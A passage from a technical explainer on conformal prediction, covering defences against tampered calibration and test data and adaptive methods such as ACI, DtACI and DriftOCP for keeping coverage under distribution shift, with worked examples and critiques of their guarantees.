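The defence is to use the highest threshold the clean calibration data could have produced, given the observed data and a limit on how many examples the attacker changed. A simple version uses only the ranks of the scores. If the attacker changed at most k scores, the score k places above the usual threshold is high enough. With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, one changed example moves the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 91st. Ten changed examples would require the 100th, which does not exist, so the prediction set would have to contain every answer.

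Zargarbashi and colleagues can improve on this when the attacker can alter each calibration image only slightly, which limits how much its score can change. They write the search for the highest threshold as an optimisation problem that standard software solves in a few minutes. The same formulation also covers changed labels. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a 90% target, with calibration sets of 100 to 150 images.

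| Labels changed | Ordinary coverage | Robust coverage | Robust set size with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 |

Protecting against a few changed labels therefore enlarges the prediction sets only slightly. The same is true of protecting against small changes to three calibration images, which gave sets of about 1.8 labels at radii of 0.12 and 0.25. If the attacker may alter every calibration image, the average set grows to 3.2 labels at a radius of 0.12 and to 7.3 of the 10 labels at 0.25. Coverage on clean data is then 97.7% and 99.6%, respectively.

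A user can guard against altered test and calibration data together by combining the higher threshold with the bounds on the test scores.

### Fewer noisy copies

Running the network on 10,000 noisy copies takes 10,000 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) needs far fewer copies because it reduces the result for each one to a yes or a no.

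1. Fix a share p, such as 60%.
2. Find the lowest threshold t at which enough calibration images pass the following test: at least 60% of the image's noisy copies give the true label a score of t or less. "Enough" means (1 − α)(n + 1) of the n images, as in ordinary conformal prediction.
3. Work out how far an attack can lower that share. By the smoothing bound, it can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), which is 40% if δ/σ = 0.5.
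4. For a test image, output every label that scores t or less on at least 40% of the noisy copies.

The bound in step 3 is a single number for the whole data set, whereas the 2024 method needs a separate calculation for every calibration image. Sampling error still needs a correction, but confidence intervals for yes-or-no counts are tighter than those for averages. The score also no longer has to lie between 0 and 1.

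On CIFAR-10, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method produced small sets with about 150 copies, while the 2024 method's sets grew considerably with fewer than 2,000. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where the correction has to hold for 1,000 labels at once. With 2,000 copies and a 90% target, the 2024 method returned every label, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski had to lower the target to 85% for some comparisons. The correction did not make their own sets much larger.

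They also tested a form of smoothing that needs no correction, because the user can calculate the probabilities exactly. It guards against changes with a limited ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. On CIFAR-10, its sets were much smaller than those from Gaussian noise at the same radius. But the ℓ1 distance is never smaller than the ℓ2 distance, so the same radius allows an attacker fewer possible changes, which partly explains the smaller sets.

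In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) add noise once to each calibration and test image, then run ordinary conformal prediction on the noisy images at a higher coverage level. They bound the coverage rather than the score.

For a given clean test image, let β be the probability, over the noise in its copy, that the set contains the true label. Whether the set contains that label is a yes-or-no function of the noisy input, so the smoothing bound applies, and an attack can't reduce the probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − δ/σ). This function is convex in β, so the bound also holds for the average over test images, as with the divergence balls. To keep 90% coverage under attack, the user therefore needs clean coverage of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) + δ/σ). If δ/σ = 0.5, that is 96.3%, the same number as in the earlier example, but here it is the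 quantile level. It requires at least 26 calibration images instead of 9.

The resulting sets are about as large as those of the yes-or-no method with 70 to 110 copies. Because the method needs so little computation per image, the user can run a larger and more accurate network, which makes the sets even smaller. The method also works for intervals around numerical predictions. Zargarbashi and colleagues don't claim that it beats the others when computation is unlimited.

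This guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones because coverage holds only on average over the noise. The earlier proofs show that an answer covered on the clean input stays covered after the attack, apart from sampling error. Here, an image covered half of the time before an attack may be covered only 31% of the time after an attack with δ/σ = 0.5, and the average then depends on other images that are almost always covered. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break the guarantee, so the user must draw fresh noise after the input arrives. The methods that use many copies need the same precaution, because their confidence bounds are also valid only if the altered input doesn't depend on the noise.

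### Bounds from the network itself

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary et al., 2024) uses a neural network verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. These limits give upper and lower bounds on the scores, either for the calibration images or for the test image. Because the method adds no noise, it has no sampling error and no σ to choose.

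A verifier can also handle other distances, such as a limit on the change to each pixel value. Gaussian smoothing is a poor fit for that kind of attack. Changing every value in a CIFAR image by one storage step produces an ℓ2 distance of 0.22, already more than the radius of 0.125 in Gendler and colleagues' tests.

A verifier needs access to the network's weights, and it works only for fairly simple networks and small radii. At a radius of 0.02, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that their prediction sets were half as large as those published by Jeary and colleagues. The gap may be partly due to differences between the networks rather than between the bounds.

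*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) takes a third approach, using networks designed to limit how steeply their outputs can change. If the score's slope is at most L, the user can set M = Lδ and needs neither noisy copies nor a verifier. Prediction takes about as much computation as with an ordinary network. However, the user has to train such a network first, and the limit on its slope may make it less accurate.

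### Covering most changes instead of all

All of these methods require the set to cover the true answer even under the most harmful change. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (Ghosh et al., 2023) instead draws changes at random from a chosen distribution and requires the set to cover the true answer only for most of them.

The method takes a quantile of quantiles. For each calibration example, it finds a score high enough for a chosen share of the random changes. It then sets the threshold at a quantile of these scores across all examples. If the chosen share is 95% and the threshold is high enough for 94.7% of the examples, a random change to a random example leaves the true answer covered with probability at least 0.95 × 0.947, or about 90%. Raising the chosen share gives more protection against unusual changes but makes the prediction sets larger.

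This guarantee is sensible for random sensor noise but offers very little protection against an attacker, because a random change to an image hardly ever resembles a deliberate one. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so a random change of length δ typically moves it only about δ/55 in the direction that raises the score fastest, whereas an attacker moves it the full δ. The prediction sets can be smaller because the guarantee doesn't have to cover these rare and harmful directions.

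### What each choice protects against

The right method depends mainly on who or what might alter the data, and on how much computation each prediction can take.

| Method | Protects against | Main condition or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gendler and colleagues | Any change to a test input within δ | Holds only for exact averages |
| Yan and colleagues | The same, with sampling error included | 256 or more noisy copies, and a modified score |
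| Zargarbashi and colleagues (2024) | The same, and poisoned calibration data | Thousands of noisy copies |
| Zargarbashi and Bojchevski | Any change to a test input within δ | About 150 noisy copies on CIFAR-10 |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) | The same, on average over the noise | One noisy copy, secret until the input arrives |
| Jeary and colleagues | Any change the verifier can handle | Access to a fairly simple network |
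| Ghosh and colleagues | Most random changes | Little protection against an attacker |

Each method still needs a radius, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it. For the method with one noisy copy, we calculate that guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 78% if the user allows for δ/σ = 0.5 and the attacker changes the input by twice as much.

Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that an attacker might instead try to enlarge the prediction sets until they are useless, which doesn't violate a coverage guarantee, or might attack only certain labels. Marginal coverage is an average over all labels, so coverage for a rare label can be low even when the guarantee holds.

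The proofs assume that the inputs were exchangeable with the calibration data before the attacker changed them. If a hospital's scans come from a new group of patients, a bound on tampering doesn't correct for the difference between the groups. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski list the connection between robustness to tampering and robustness to distribution shift as unfinished work.

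## Adjusting the sets after each error

A user who learns each true answer soon after predicting it can correct the sets as errors occur, without setting a shift budget. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced one such method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI). It works on data streams in which each answer becomes known before the next prediction, as with daily stock prices.

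### The update rule

Instead of the usual 1 − α quantile of the calibration scores, ACI uses the 1 − α(t) quantile as its threshold, where α(t) is a working level that changes over time. It starts at α(1) = α, and after each step the method updates it:

α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 1 if the set at step t missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. The user chooses the step size γ, a small positive number. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. A success raises it by 0.0005, which makes them slightly smaller. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the level stays about the same when one set in ten misses.

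The working level can leave the range from 0 to 1. When the level is below 0, ACI outputs the set of all possible answers, which is an infinite interval for numerical predictions. When it is above 1, ACI outputs the empty set. The guarantee depends on both conventions.

The model, the score and the calibration data may all change from step to step, so the user can keep retraining on recent data. Gibbs and Candès tried replacing err(t) with a weighted average of past errors that favours recent ones. This made the working level move more smoothly, but the results were almost identical.

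### Why the long-run miss rate is right

The first of the proof's two steps shows that α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update changes α(t) by less than γ, lowering it after a miss and raising it otherwise. When α(t) is below 0, the set contains every answer and can't miss, so α(t) rises. It can therefore fall only from 0 or above, and never drops below −γ. Similarly, when α(t) is above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so α(t) falls and never exceeds 1 + γ.

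The second step adds up the updates. Over T steps, the level gains γα at every step and loses γ at every miss:

α(T + 1) = α(1) + γ(αT − number of misses).

Dividing by γT and rearranging gives

miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T + 1)) / (γT).

Since α(T + 1) lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the miss rate can differ from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this is 181/T, which is 0.181 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000.

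The same equation gives a much tighter limit on excess misses than the bound does, because the working level starts at 0.1 and has much less room to fall than to rise. It allows at most 21 misses more than the target, but up to 181 fewer. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate is at most 12.1% and could be zero. After 10,000 steps, it is between 8.2% and 10.2%.

The proof doesn't use probability, so the result holds for any sequence of data, even if an opponent picks each answer after seeing the prediction set. The result concerns time-averaged coverage, which is the fraction of steps at which the set contained the true answer. It doesn't give the probability that the next set will contain the true answer.

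The method also requires the true answer after every step, because the update uses err(t). Gibbs and Candès list delayed answers and answers that arrive in large batches as open problems. A hospital that confirms diagnoses only weeks later can't use the method in its current form.

### A fixed level or a learned one

Gibbs and Candès contrast ACI with the divergence balls of Cauchois and colleagues. With a divergence ball, the user fixes a single conservative quantile level in advance. ACI instead estimates the level that currently gives exactly 1 − α coverage and updates it as the data change. Cauchois and colleagues could not do this because, in their setting, the user sees no labelled data from the shifted distribution.

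Suppose a model's errors are normal and their standard deviation suddenly grows by 20%. Restoring 90% coverage then requires a quantile level of 95.2%. A user with a chi-squared budget of 0.05 already uses a level of 96.1%, so coverage never falls below 90%, but the intervals were too wide before the shift. ACI's intervals have about the right width before the shift, but the miss rate then jumps from 10% to 17%. To restore coverage, the working level must fall from 0.1 to 0.048. By the equation above, this takes about 10 (0.052/0.005) more misses than the target rate would give, spread over a few hundred steps.

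ACI can also narrow the intervals again if the prediction errors shrink, whereas a worst-case threshold stays high. But it widens them in response to a shift only after an interval has missed the true value, so it is a poor choice where a single miss could be disastrous.

### Stock prices, votes and electricity

Gibbs and Candès first predicted the volatility of stocks, measured as the square of each day's relative price change. Their model was GARCH(1,1), a standard formula that predicts the next day's volatility from the latest price change and the previous prediction. They refitted it every day to the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. They scored each prediction by dividing the size of its error by the predicted volatility, and used the last 1,250 scores for calibration. They set γ = 0.005 and aimed for 90% coverage.

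Coverage averaged over moving windows of 500 trading days shows whether the misses clustered. In random sequences with a 10% chance of a miss at each step, this average usually stays within about three percentage points of 90%. ACI's coverage stayed within the range of the random sequences. With a fixed level, coverage strayed much further, and the sets failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

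The main results for adaptive conformal inference (ACI) cover four of the twelve stocks and indices tested, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them. This selection exaggerates ACI's advantage over the fixed level, but ACI also performed well on the other eight.

When Gibbs and Candès used the plain error as the score, without dividing by the predicted volatility, ACI's local coverage swung much further from 90%. Plain errors grow and shrink with market volatility, so the level that would give 90% coverage keeps moving and ACI lags behind it. A larger step size partly reduced the swings. The long-run guarantee is the same for both scores, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

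The second test recreated election night in 2020, when *The Washington Post* used conformal prediction to estimate vote totals. Gibbs and Candès predicted Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 US counties from census data and the previous election result. They ordered the counties by time zone from east to west, and randomly within each zone. With a fixed level, coverage over windows of 300 counties dropped sharply when the time zone changed. With ACI, coverage stayed at about 90% and varied about as much as it would if misses were random.

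This setup was easier than a real election night, because each county's result arrived before the next prediction. A real forecaster needs predictions for hundreds of unfinished counties at once. Large urban counties also tend to report late, which the artificial order does not reflect.

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, tested ACI on hourly French electricity prices in 2019. They calibrated on the preceding year and a half, moving this window forward through the year. With a fixed level, the intervals covered more than the intended 90% of prices, probably because 2019 had few of the price peaks of earlier years. ACI with γ = 0.01 or 0.05 reduced this excess and gave the narrowest intervals of the methods that reached the target. However, the comparison uses the median width, which hides infinite intervals if they make up less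 than half of the total.

### Choosing the step size

A larger γ shortens the recovery after a shift but makes the working level less stable. In the example with 20% larger errors, γ = 0.05 would reduce the number of extra misses during adaptation from ten to one. However, every random miss moves the level, even if the data never shift. With independent data and perfectly estimated quantiles, the coverage of successive sets has a standard deviation of about √(γα(1 − α)/2). For a 90% target, that is 1.5 percentage points with γ = 0.005 and nearly 5 with γ = 0.05.

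These fluctuations also make the intervals wider on average, because lowering the working level usually adds more width than raising it by the same amount removes. Zaffran and colleagues derive a formula for this cost when the data are exchangeable and γ is small. For normal errors and a 90% target, it gives 0.3% extra width with γ = 0.005 and 1.6% with γ = 0.03. (The paper attaches the second figure to α = 0.01, but the formula yields it for α = 0.1.)

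When successive errors are similar, a larger step can help. Zaffran and colleagues simulated a series in which each error was 0.99 times the previous one plus a little noise. Over 500 predictions with a 90% target, a fixed level covered 72.6% of the answers and missed long runs of them. ACI covered 90% with a step size of γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05, and it reacted sooner with the larger step. However, infinite intervals became more frequent as γ grew.

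Gibbs and Candès analyse the trade-off with a hidden Markov model. They assume that an unseen state, such as a calm or a turbulent market, determines the distribution of the data at each step, and that the next state depends only on the current one. In each state, some ideal level α* would give exactly 1 − α coverage. Let Δ be the average change in α* from one step to the next, and let L limit how steeply the miss probability changes with the working level. Once the process has settled into its long-run behaviour,

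average of (miss probability − α)² ≤ L(1 + γ)Δ/γ + Lγ/2.

The proof tracks the squared distance between the working level and α*. On average, the updates reduce this distance when the miss probability differs from its target, while random misses and movements of α* increase it. In the long run the increases and reductions balance, which gives the bound. Its first term is the error from lagging behind the shift, which falls as γ grows, and its second is the error from reacting to chance, which rises with γ.

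The bound is smallest at γ = √(2Δ), and this step size doubles when Δ quadruples. The value γ = 0.005 minimizes the bound if α* moves by 0.0000125 per step on average. With L = 1, the bound then allows a typical deviation of about seven percentage points from the intended 10% miss rate, so it is too loose to be a practical guarantee. Δ is also unknown in advance. Gibbs and Candès chose γ = 0.005 for their experiments because it kept the working level fairly stable while still letting it adapt to the shifts.

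Zaffran and colleagues avoid committing to one step size by running ACI with many values of γ at once and combining the intervals, giving more weight to those that have performed well. In their main simulations, the combined intervals covered at least 89.8% of the answers for a 90% target, however strong the dependence was. They did not prove that the combination keeps ACI's long-run guarantee.

### What an average can hide

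A guarantee on time-averaged coverage does not limit how the misses cluster. If they all fall within a fraction p of the steps, the miss rate there is α/p. With α = 0.1, that is 40% when p = 0.25 and 100% when p = 0.1. An electricity demand forecaster could miss on 40% of winter days and on no other days, and still meet the 90% coverage guarantee.

ACI's proof does limit such clusters when they are long enough. Summing the updates over any k consecutive steps, not just the first k, shows that with γ = 0.005 the number of misses exceeds αk by at most 202. A winter of hourly forecasts has about 2,160 steps, so its miss rate is at most about 19%. A winter of daily forecasts has only 90 steps, so the bound would allow every forecast to miss. The next section covers methods that offer guarantees over shorter periods.

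Achieving the target average coverage also doesn't make the sets informative. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, point out that a forecaster could "cheat" by outputting all possible answers on 90% of the steps and the empty set on the rest. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a "Trivial Predictor" in its comparisons. This predictor ignores the data and, for a 90% target, repeats a cycle of nine infinite sets and one empty set. Its miss rate is exactly 10% after each full cycle, which is closer to the target than ACI's guarantee requires.

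ACI isn't designed to balance one error against another, but its average coverage could still be right because sets that are too large make up for sets that are too small. This might happen if the working level swings from far below the ideal level to far above it. A follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022), calls this a natural criticism and credits it to Bastani and colleagues.

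### Ninety per cent coverage with no useful set

As an extreme case, suppose the calibration scores stay fixed and every new score is higher than all of them, which could happen to a river forecast during a flood larger than any on record. The target coverage is 90% and γ = 0.005.

| Steps | Working level | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1–23 | Falls from 0.1 to 0.001 | Finite sets, all of which miss |
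| 24–30 | Rises from −0.0035 to −0.0005 | Infinite sets |
| 31 | 0 | A finite set, which misses |
| 32–40 | Rises from −0.0045 to −0.0005 | Infinite sets |

From step 31 on, the procedure repeats a ten-step cycle of one miss followed by nine infinite sets. After 1,000 steps it has missed 120 times, within the permitted 121, and coverage approaches 90% as the stream continues. Yet none of the sets is useful, because each one either misses or is infinite and therefore uninformative.

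In milder cases, only a share m of the new scores, occurring at random, exceed the largest calibration score. Every finite set then misses with probability at least m, so ACI can keep the overall miss rate at α only if at most a fraction α/m of its sets are finite. With a 90% coverage target (α = 0.1) and m = 0.2, at least half of the sets must be infinite.

Keeping the working level from falling below some small positive number would prevent infinite sets. *Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Step Ahead Time-Series Forecasting Online* (2024) considers this sensible for some uses, but warns that the coverage bounds may then fail. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses ACI in safety analysis, states the bound only for a working level without this limit. In the extreme case where the calibration scores are of no use, the infinite sets guarantee the coverage, and a limit would make every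 set finite and every prediction a miss.

### How far the objections apply in practice

The extreme case depends on calibration scores that never change. Suppose the user instead calibrates on the last 1,250 scores, as in the volatility test, and the new scores all come from one distribution above the old scores. The method still misses about 20 times at the start. After those misses, the highest calibration scores are new ones, so the method can set a finite threshold that covers most future answers. Later misses still lead to a few infinite sets, but these become rare as new scores fill the window.

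Gibbs and Candès advise updating both the model and the calibration scores, though they concede that much of their 2021 theory assumes both stay fixed. The hidden Markov analysis relies on this assumption, but the bound on the long-run miss rate does not.

The experiments are also evidence against long clusters of misses, because a whole year in which ACI missed 40% of the time would have been visible in the 500-day windows. But they don't rule out useless sets, since the Trivial Predictor has exactly 90% coverage in every window of 500 steps. Ruling those out also requires measuring the size of the sets. Zaffran and colleagues did this and found that infinite intervals were common for some step sizes. When they replaced each infinite length with a large finite one, the average length grew with γ. In their follow-up paper, Gibbs and Candès report evidence that their newer method, which tunes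 γ over time, doesn't swing back and forth around the ideal level.

A time-averaged guarantee suits users who care mainly about the total number of misses. For example, a shop that stocks goods up to the top of each day's demand interval loses a similar amount of money each time demand exceeds its stock, so its yearly loss depends mainly on the number of misses, provided that the intervals are finite. The guarantee is less suitable for medical diagnosis, because a patient diagnosed in a week of poor coverage gains nothing from good coverage in the rest of the year.

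### When the guarantee is stricter than chance

Holding the long-run miss rate close to its target also has a drawback when the distribution does not shift. Suppose the data are independent and a user knows the ideal 90% sets. The number of misses after T steps still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.09T), which is 30 after 10,000 steps and 300 after a million. ACI with γ = 0.005 keeps the number of misses within 181 of the target, so in a long stream it must sometimes depart from the ideal sets just to correct the count.

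Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study methods whose miss rate over T steps must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target α for every data sequence, so a larger β means a stricter guarantee. Assuming independent data from one distribution, they calculate how often exactly one of the method's set and the ideal set must contain the true answer.

For the best possible method, this count grows like √T as long as β is at most ½. Disagreement of this size is unavoidable even without a long-run guarantee, because any method has to learn the threshold from data. For β above ½, the guarantee is stricter than chance variation, and the count grows like T^β. ACI with a constant step size has β = 1, so its coverage keeps fluctuating however long it runs. Shrinking the steps over time helps, but the count still grows faster than necessary, like T^((1+β)/2).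 With β = ½, that is T^0.75 instead of √T.

The method that achieves the best rate uses ordinary split conformal prediction, calibrated on all past scores, and counts the misses. It outputs all possible answers if another miss would break the limit, and the empty set if another success would. In 500 simulated runs of 250,000 steps each, with independent data, this method accumulated less disagreement with the ideal sets than ACI did under the same long-run guarantee.

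Under a shift, the same method can behave much like the Trivial Predictor. If the prediction errors double in size, ordinary 90% sets miss about 41% of the time until enough new scores have entered the calibration data. Once the count of misses reaches its limit, the method has to replace about three quarters of the sets with the set of all answers. ACI is at least designed to find a better threshold, although the long-run guarantee doesn't require it. Gui and colleagues leave open how to guarantee the long-run miss rate while keeping the sets informative as the data drift.

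## Guarantees for shorter periods, groups and stopping times

A method can have the right average coverage in the long run and still cover too rarely for a month or for one group, or produce a series of useless sets. Several newer methods are designed to prevent this. Dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), from Gibbs and Candès's 2022 follow-up paper, keeps the update rule of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) but tunes its step size as the data arrive, so that the sets perform well over every period of a chosen length.

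### Running several step sizes at once

DtACI judges each working level by its pinball loss. Let b(t) be the highest working level at which the set at step t would still have contained the true answer. A level a below b(t) gives a wider set than necessary, and a level above b(t) gives a miss. The loss is

α(b(t) − a) if a ≤ b(t), and (1 − α)(a − b(t)) if a > b(t).

With α = 0.1, a level that is too high incurs nine times the loss of one that is too low by the same amount, so the level with the lowest average loss misses 10% of the time. The slope of the loss is −α after a success and 1 − α after a miss. In both cases this equals err(t) − α, so each ACI update is a gradient descent step on this loss with step size γ.

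DtACI works as follows.

1. Run several copies of ACI side by side with different step sizes. The experiments used eight, from 0.001 to 0.128, each twice the one before.
2. Give each copy a weight, and form the prediction set from the weighted average of their working levels.
3. After learning the true answer, multiply each copy's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where η controls how fast poor performance reduces the weight.
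4. Take a small share σ of the total weight and divide it equally among the copies.
5. Update each copy's level according to whether its own set would have missed.

Step 4 stops any weight from shrinking to almost nothing. Without it, a copy with large steps could lose almost all its weight during a calm year and regain it slowly after a sudden shift. Zaffran and colleagues' method for combining step sizes has this weakness because it counts old and recent losses about equally.

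Gibbs and Candès compared DtACI with Zaffran and colleagues' method in a simulation with three phases. We calculate that a fixed threshold would cover between 89% and 91% of answers in the calm first and third phases, and alternate between 41% and 99.7% in the second. Zaffran and colleagues' method was slow to increase its step size in the second phase and never reduced it in the third, where its coverage errors stayed large. DtACI adjusted its step size both times. It did slightly worse than the other methods when the data never shifted, because its step size can't fall to zero.

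On the stock data from the original ACI paper, DtACI's coverage over 500-day windows varied about as much as it would if misses were random. This was true even with the plain-error score, where ACI's coverage had varied widely. DtACI also did well on forecasts of COVID-19 cases in four large US counties, where each wave of infections shifted the data.

A method that only adjusted for its past errors would cover too much when the working level is low and too little when it is high. Gibbs and Candès grouped the days by working level and found coverage close to 90% in most groups.

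### Low regret and correct coverage

DtACI's guarantee concerns regret, which is a method's total loss minus the total loss of a benchmark. Here the benchmark is the sequence of ideal levels α*(t), each of which gives exactly 1 − α coverage at its step. Over any interval of the chosen length n, the average regret per step is at most of the order of

√(log n / n) + √(V/n),

where V is the total distance that the ideal level moves during the interval. The first term includes the cost of learning which copies to trust, and the second is the cost of following the shift. The bound holds for any data and for every interval of length n, wherever it begins.

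At practical interval lengths, however, the bound is very loose. Gibbs and Candès set η and σ for n = 500. With their eight step sizes, a 90% target and no shift, we calculate that their proof gives a bound of about 0.10 on the average regret. The ideal level has an average loss of only 0.045. The Trivial Predictor from the previous section, which repeats nine infinite sets and one empty set, has an average loss of 0.09 on such data, so its regret of 0.045 is within the bound. A longer interval would give a bound tight enough to exclude this predictor, but would weaken the control over short periods.

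Low regret also doesn't guarantee correct coverage, because the pinball loss depends on how far the level is from b(t), not on how often the sets miss. Suppose half the values of b(t) lie between 0.100 and 0.101. Raising the working level from 0.100 to 0.101 then increases the miss rate from 10% to 60% but adds at most 0.0005 to the average loss.

Gibbs and Candès need two more assumptions to draw conclusions about coverage from regret. The density of b(t) must be at least some p > 0 everywhere between 0 and 1, so that any error in the level adds to the regret. The miss probability must also not rise too steeply with the level, so that a nearly correct level gives nearly correct coverage. Even with p = 1, an average regret of 0.10 allows a typical error of 0.45 in the working level. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of good local coverage than the theorem.

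DtACI also lacks ACI's exact long-run guarantee. Its long-run miss rate is guaranteed to approach α only if η and σ shrink to zero, but shrinking them makes the method slower to adapt. Gibbs and Candès recommend keeping both constant or nearly so and accepting the resulting bias, which was negligible in their examples.

### All interval lengths, and shrinking steps

Bhatnagar and colleagues' strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (2023) removes the need to choose an interval length. It starts a new copy of a threshold-updating rule at every step and stops each copy after a set lifetime. Most copies have short lifetimes and a few have long ones, so the method combines thresholds learned from the recent past with ones learned over longer periods. Its regret on every interval of length k grows roughly like √k, for all k at once, so the average regret per step shrinks roughly like 1/√k.

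The benchmark is the best single threshold for the interval, chosen in hindsight. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) object in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that a single threshold is a poor benchmark when the data drift. This is less of a problem on short intervals because the ideal threshold has less time to change. But the regret is still measured in pinball loss, so its relation to coverage is uncertain, as it is for DtACI.

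In another 2024 paper, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates addressed the fluctuations that a constant step size causes in stable data. They update the threshold q directly, with steps η(t) that shrink over time:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + η(t)(err(t) − α).

For any sequence of scores between 0 and B, and a starting threshold in the same range, the miss rate after T steps differs from α by at most (B + η(1))/(Tη(T)). With B = 1 and η(t) = 1/√t, this bound is 2/√T, or two percentage points after 10,000 steps. If the data are independent draws from one distribution and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the coverage of each new set also approaches 1 − α. Liang and colleagues point out that this second result is asymptotic and doesn't readily extend to drifting data.

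The drawback of a decaying step size is a slow response to late shifts. If the standard deviation of normal errors jumps from 0.5 to 2 at step 4,000, the 90% threshold must rise from 0.82 to 3.29. With η(t) = 1/√t, the step size has fallen to 0.016 by then, so the rise takes at least 156 more misses than the target rate would give. With a constant step size of 0.5, it takes only about five extra misses, but every chance miss before the shift would raise the threshold by 0.45, more than half its value.

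### Coverage within groups and at each threshold

Multivalid conformal prediction, by Bastani and colleagues, requires the long-run miss rate to be α within each group of inputs and also among the steps at which the method used each threshold. The user names the groups, such as children or winter days, and they may overlap. The method chooses each threshold from a grid.

The second requirement rules out methods that alternate between empty and full sets, such as the Trivial Predictor, because neither kind of set has a miss rate of 10% by itself.

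To meet these requirements, the method keeps a tally for each pair of group and grid cell, recording how far the number of misses is from its target. When a new input arrives, it combines the tallies of the input's groups. If the sets have missed too often at every threshold, it uses the highest one, and if they have missed too rarely at every threshold, it uses the lowest. Otherwise, two neighbouring cells have errors in opposite directions, and the method picks at random between two almost identical thresholds, one on each side of the cells' shared boundary. A miss makes one tally worse and the other better, and the method sets the odds so that these effects roughly cancel on average, whatever the answer is. This works only if scores rarely fall between the two thresholds.

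Guaranteeing coverage for more groups and thresholds requires more data. Twenty separate groups and 40 thresholds produce 800 tallies, so a stream of 10,000 steps provides only 12.5 steps per tally on average. The guarantee also still holds only on average over time. An electricity forecaster can get a guarantee for winter days by defining them as a group, but the misses might still cluster in one winter.

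In Gibbs and Candès's tests, multivalid prediction did well on stable data but hardly adapted to shifts. On stock data, its coverage was often almost the same as with a fixed level. These tests used a version without groups, so they don't measure the method's main advantage.

### Adding up the gaps in coverage

Liang and colleagues measure regret in coverage instead of pinball loss. At each step, they calculate the absolute difference between 1 − α and the probability, given all past data, that the new set contains the true answer. The training-conditional cumulative regret is the sum of these differences, averaged over possible data streams.

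Under this measure, sets that are too large don't offset sets that are too small. The Trivial Predictor has a gap of 0.1 for each full set and 0.9 for each empty one, for a total of 1,800 over 10,000 steps. Low regret also implies good average coverage, because the average coverage probability differs from its target by at most the regret divided by T.

In return, the theory assumes that the examples are independent, although their distribution may change. Many series of prices or temperatures violate this assumption, but ACI's long-run guarantee holds without it.

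Liang and colleagues' algorithm, DriftOCP, uses a fixed model or one trained on separate data.

1. Divide the stream into rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 steps and so on.
2. During each round, use the 1 − α quantile of the previous round's scores as the threshold.
3. After each answer, examine every block of consecutive steps in the current round that ends at this step. Take the difference between the actual and expected number of successes in the block, and divide it by the square root of the block's length.
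4. If the result exceeds an alarm level for any block, start again with a round of 3 steps, keeping the old threshold until that round ends.

Checking only the whole round could miss a slow oscillation, because an early period of excess coverage might cancel a later shortage.

### The cost of abrupt and gradual shifts

If the distribution changes abruptly N times in T steps, DriftOCP's regret grows like √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. This is because a threshold estimated from m scores typically gives coverage that is off by about 1/√m, and these errors add up to about √n over a stable stretch of n steps. The total over N + 1 stretches is largest when they are equally long, which gives √((N + 1)T).

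For gradual drift over T steps, let K be the sum of the largest changes at each step, over all thresholds, in the probability that the score falls below a threshold. Calibrating on the last w scores causes a sampling error of about 1/√w and an error of about wK/T from outdated scores. The two errors are equal when w = (T/K)^(2/3), and the average gap in coverage is then about (K/T)^(1/3). Over T steps, this adds up to K^(1/3)T^(2/3), on top of the √T that remains without drift.

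Liang and colleagues prove that no method that chooses its thresholds from past scores can achieve a better worst-case rate, apart from logarithmic factors. If we also ignore constants, the regret over 10,000 steps is about 173 with two abrupt changes, or an average gap of 1.7 percentage points. With gradual drift and K = 1, it is about 564, or 5.6 points. If the distribution can change at every step, N is as large as T and the bound no longer limits the average gap.

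The proof uses an alarm level of 24√log(4τ), where τ is the step at which the current round began. For a 90% target, we calculate that the detector couldn't raise its first alarm before about step 17,000, even if every set missed. The experiments had only 10,000 steps and used an alarm level of 4, so they test the idea but not the version with the guarantee. At a level of 4, twenty misses in a row trigger an alarm. If the standard deviation of normally distributed errors suddenly quadruples, the miss rate rises to 68% and an alarm takes about 48 steps. Sets that are too wide take more than 1,600 steps to trigger an alarm, although the next round may correct them sooner.

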